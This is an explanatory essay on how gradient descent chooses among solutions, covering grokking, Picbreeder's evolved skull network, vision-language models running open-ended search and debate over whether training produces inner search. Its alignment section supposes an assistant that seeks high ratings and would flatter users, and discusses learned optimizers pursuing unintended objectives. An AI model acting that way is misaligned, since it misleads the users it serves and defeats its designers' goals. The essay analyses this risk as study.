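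Random guessing works surprisingly well for improving pretrained language models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made thousands of copies of a model, added small random changes to the weights of each, and kept the copies that did best on a set of training questions. When 50 of these copies voted on each answer, they mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods that used the same amount of training compute, although voting takes more compute per answer. Some of the improvement came from better-formatted answers. Between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, larger models had a larger share of random changes that helped. Most of these helpful changes improved one skill but made others worse.

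The same method would fail on an untrained language model, because good settings are too rare near its starting weights. In a small experiment with curves, Gan and Isola found useful variety near the trained weights only after training on several kinds of curve. Gradient descent therefore seems necessary to reach the right region, even if a large model has many good solutions there.

### From memorising to a rule

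A network can also find a general solution long after it has memorised its training data. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on clock-style arithmetic. They trained one on half of all possible division questions with numbers that wrap around at 97. It answered nearly all of those correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

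In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined how a network that had learned addition with numbers that wrap around at 113 worked out its answers. It converted the numbers into angles and added them by rotation. On an ordinary clock, for example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. The network had been building this method while it still answered new questions poorly. The memorised answers faded later, which made the improvement look sudden.

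Weight decay probably caused the change. Thousands of memorised answers require larger weights than a single rule, so the penalty on large weights still favours the rule after both solutions fit the data. Similarly, the two-weight model's prediction for the new inputs drifts from 5 to 1 while its fit to the training example hardly changes.

Grokking is the clearest case of gradient descent replacing a poor account of the data with a better one, and training accuracy doesn't reveal the change. But the penalty was lower for the rule, so the two solutions were not equally good by the measure that training used. The tasks were also tiny, and the networks were trained on the same examples repeatedly. Language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times, so these experiments don't show how often they make the same kind of change.

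### The same picture from different networks

In those experiments, performance on new questions identified the general solution. But two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two such networks, each of which draws the same picture of a skull.

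The networks take the coordinates of a point and return its colour. One of them, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from about 2008 to 2016. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program made new pictures by randomly changing the networks behind them. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers, gave a copy random weights and trained it with SGD until its picture looked identical to the original.

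Because the input is only a position, each neuron's activity can also be shown as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are left-right symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, after 12 layers of disorderly patterns. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea with several unconnected mechanisms, and "entangled" means that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another.

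Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the SGD network, changing any single weight only distorted the picture. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but they also released the complete set. Changing many weights at once in random directions showed a similar difference between the networks.

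By Harman's criteria, the evolved network has the better explanation of the picture. Its single mechanism accounts for both halves of the skull, whereas the SGD network uses a separate one for each, like the sprinkler and the road-sweeper. The ellipse and force networks also differed internally, and both predicted orbits well, but their predictions were not identical.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SGD, though. Picbreeder produced each new generation by changing weights at random, so a network was more likely to become an ancestor if those changes gave interesting pictures. This selected for networks that do well when their weights are changed, which is what the test measures, whereas the loss that SGD minimized didn't reward this. The SGD network was also trained on every point of a single picture, so it had no unseen points that symmetry could have helped it predict and no second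 skull for which it could have reused a mouth. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead SGD to a unified representation, perhaps through something like grokking.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that pursuing a fixed target causes more of the problem than using gradients does. They base this on earlier work in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular pictures without human users. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. When users evolved the skull, symmetry came first, then something like a face, and only later the skull, so each stage could build on the last. A language model instead learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop separate arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

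The evidence from large models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It might have learned a single method of counting or just separate methods that all work, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. A 2025 version of GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a picture of a man's hand but not to an ape's. It may have used two separate procedures, or pictures of apes' hands may simply be rarer. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of networks' internals, including one that found Othello-GPT used many narrow rules. These studies are better evidence of fracture, but they don't show how common it is in current language models.

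If an open-ended search leads to better representations, it would be useful to run one without people. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its visitors with vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. In 2,000 sessions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the parents and which pictures to publish. Its pictures covered a list of everyday objects almost as well as the human collection did, scoring 0.087 compared with 0.089 for the human collection and 0.080 for random choices. But their visual variety was 0.614, barely above the 0.612 for random choices and well below the human 0.681. The model often published dozens of slight variations on one picture.

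Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised the visual variety of its pictures to 0.665. The variety of their meanings also rose, to slightly above the human level, but 10 to 20 per cent of these collections consisted of noisy patterns with no clear subject. Making a quarter of the model's choices random increased variety without making recognisable objects rarer. Showing it more of its earlier choices did not reliably help. These results suggest that current models are poor substitutes for a crowd of curious people. The study doesn't test the hypothesis about representations, because Earle and colleagues compared the pictures and their ancestry rather than the networks' internal mechanisms.

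### Does training select models that search?

The same problem arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because models with the same loss can have different goals. Suppose one assistant tries to help its users and another tries to get high ratings. If helpful answers always received the highest ratings in training, the two would have the same loss, but they would behave differently once flattery earned higher ratings than help.

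*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that training may favour models that search among possible actions for the one that best serves some objective. A table of good chess moves for every position would be impossibly large, but a program that looks ahead and scores the resulting positions can be short. So if training favours compact solutions, it should favour search. But the model might learn a different objective from the one its designers intended.

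*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, objects that a short program can be very slow. As an extreme example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each step of its output, so any computation it uses for search is unavailable for learned shortcuts, which may give better answers. The post allows that search could work better where there are few shortcuts, as in randomly generated mazes.

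In the discussion below the post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replies that search need not mean trying options one by one, since people solve hard problems mostly through subproblems and analogies, and these methods work on many kinds of problem. The post's author would not call this very search-like, so they disagree partly about what counts as search. The objection is also less relevant to current models than to those of 2022, because a model that writes a long chain of thought can use more computation on harder problems and compare its options in writing.

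Another participant in the discussion suggests that behaviour with a short description should take up more volume in parameter space, so gradient descent from a random start should be more likely to find it. The author gives a counterexample in which the whole model is a square matrix. Matrices that send different inputs to the same output are simpler in one sense, but a random matrix is almost never one of them. Simpler behaviour therefore takes up more volume only under further assumptions about how parameters produce behaviour.

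The experiments on volume can't settle the matter, because they measured accuracy on images, not whether a network searches or what it searches for. *qapr 4 inductive biases*, a review written with alignment in mind, notes a similar gap in the theory of very wide networks. Researchers can use the theory to rank functions by frequency, meaning how rapidly their outputs vary, and predict which ones a network will learn easily. They can't as easily rank functions by how much each would make a network value something specific, such as geese. So knowing that training favors smooth functions or small weights doesn't help much in predicting whether it will produce the helpful assistant or the one whose goal is high ratings.

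### Local and global search over models

An ideal Bayesian learner would keep both assistants as hypotheses as long as both fitted the data. When they disagreed about what to do, it could ask a person. Its search is global because it considers the whole space of hypotheses. Gradient descent is a local search and ends with a single model, typically one that was easy to reach from its starting point. Some alignment researchers conclude that the safety of the result depends heavily on inductive bias.

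Training many models and comparing them would help if each run drew its solution at random from all those that fit. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites evidence from 2021 that SGD comes close to this kind of Bayesian sampling. Peleg and Hein's results count against this, at least for small training sets, because SGD's solutions were much better than typical ones. Even perfect sampling would almost never produce the intended model if that model had only a tiny share of the volume.

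Other researchers reply that a local search in training can produce a model that searches widely in use. Evolution also searches locally, changing genomes a little at a time, but it produced scientists who compare radically different theories. A trained network might likewise propose several explanations of a situation and weigh them before it answers. If so, the local search in training would not limit which hypotheses the model could consider. It would still matter for safety, because training would have selected how the model proposes and ranks hypotheses, and whatever goal it uses them to pursue.
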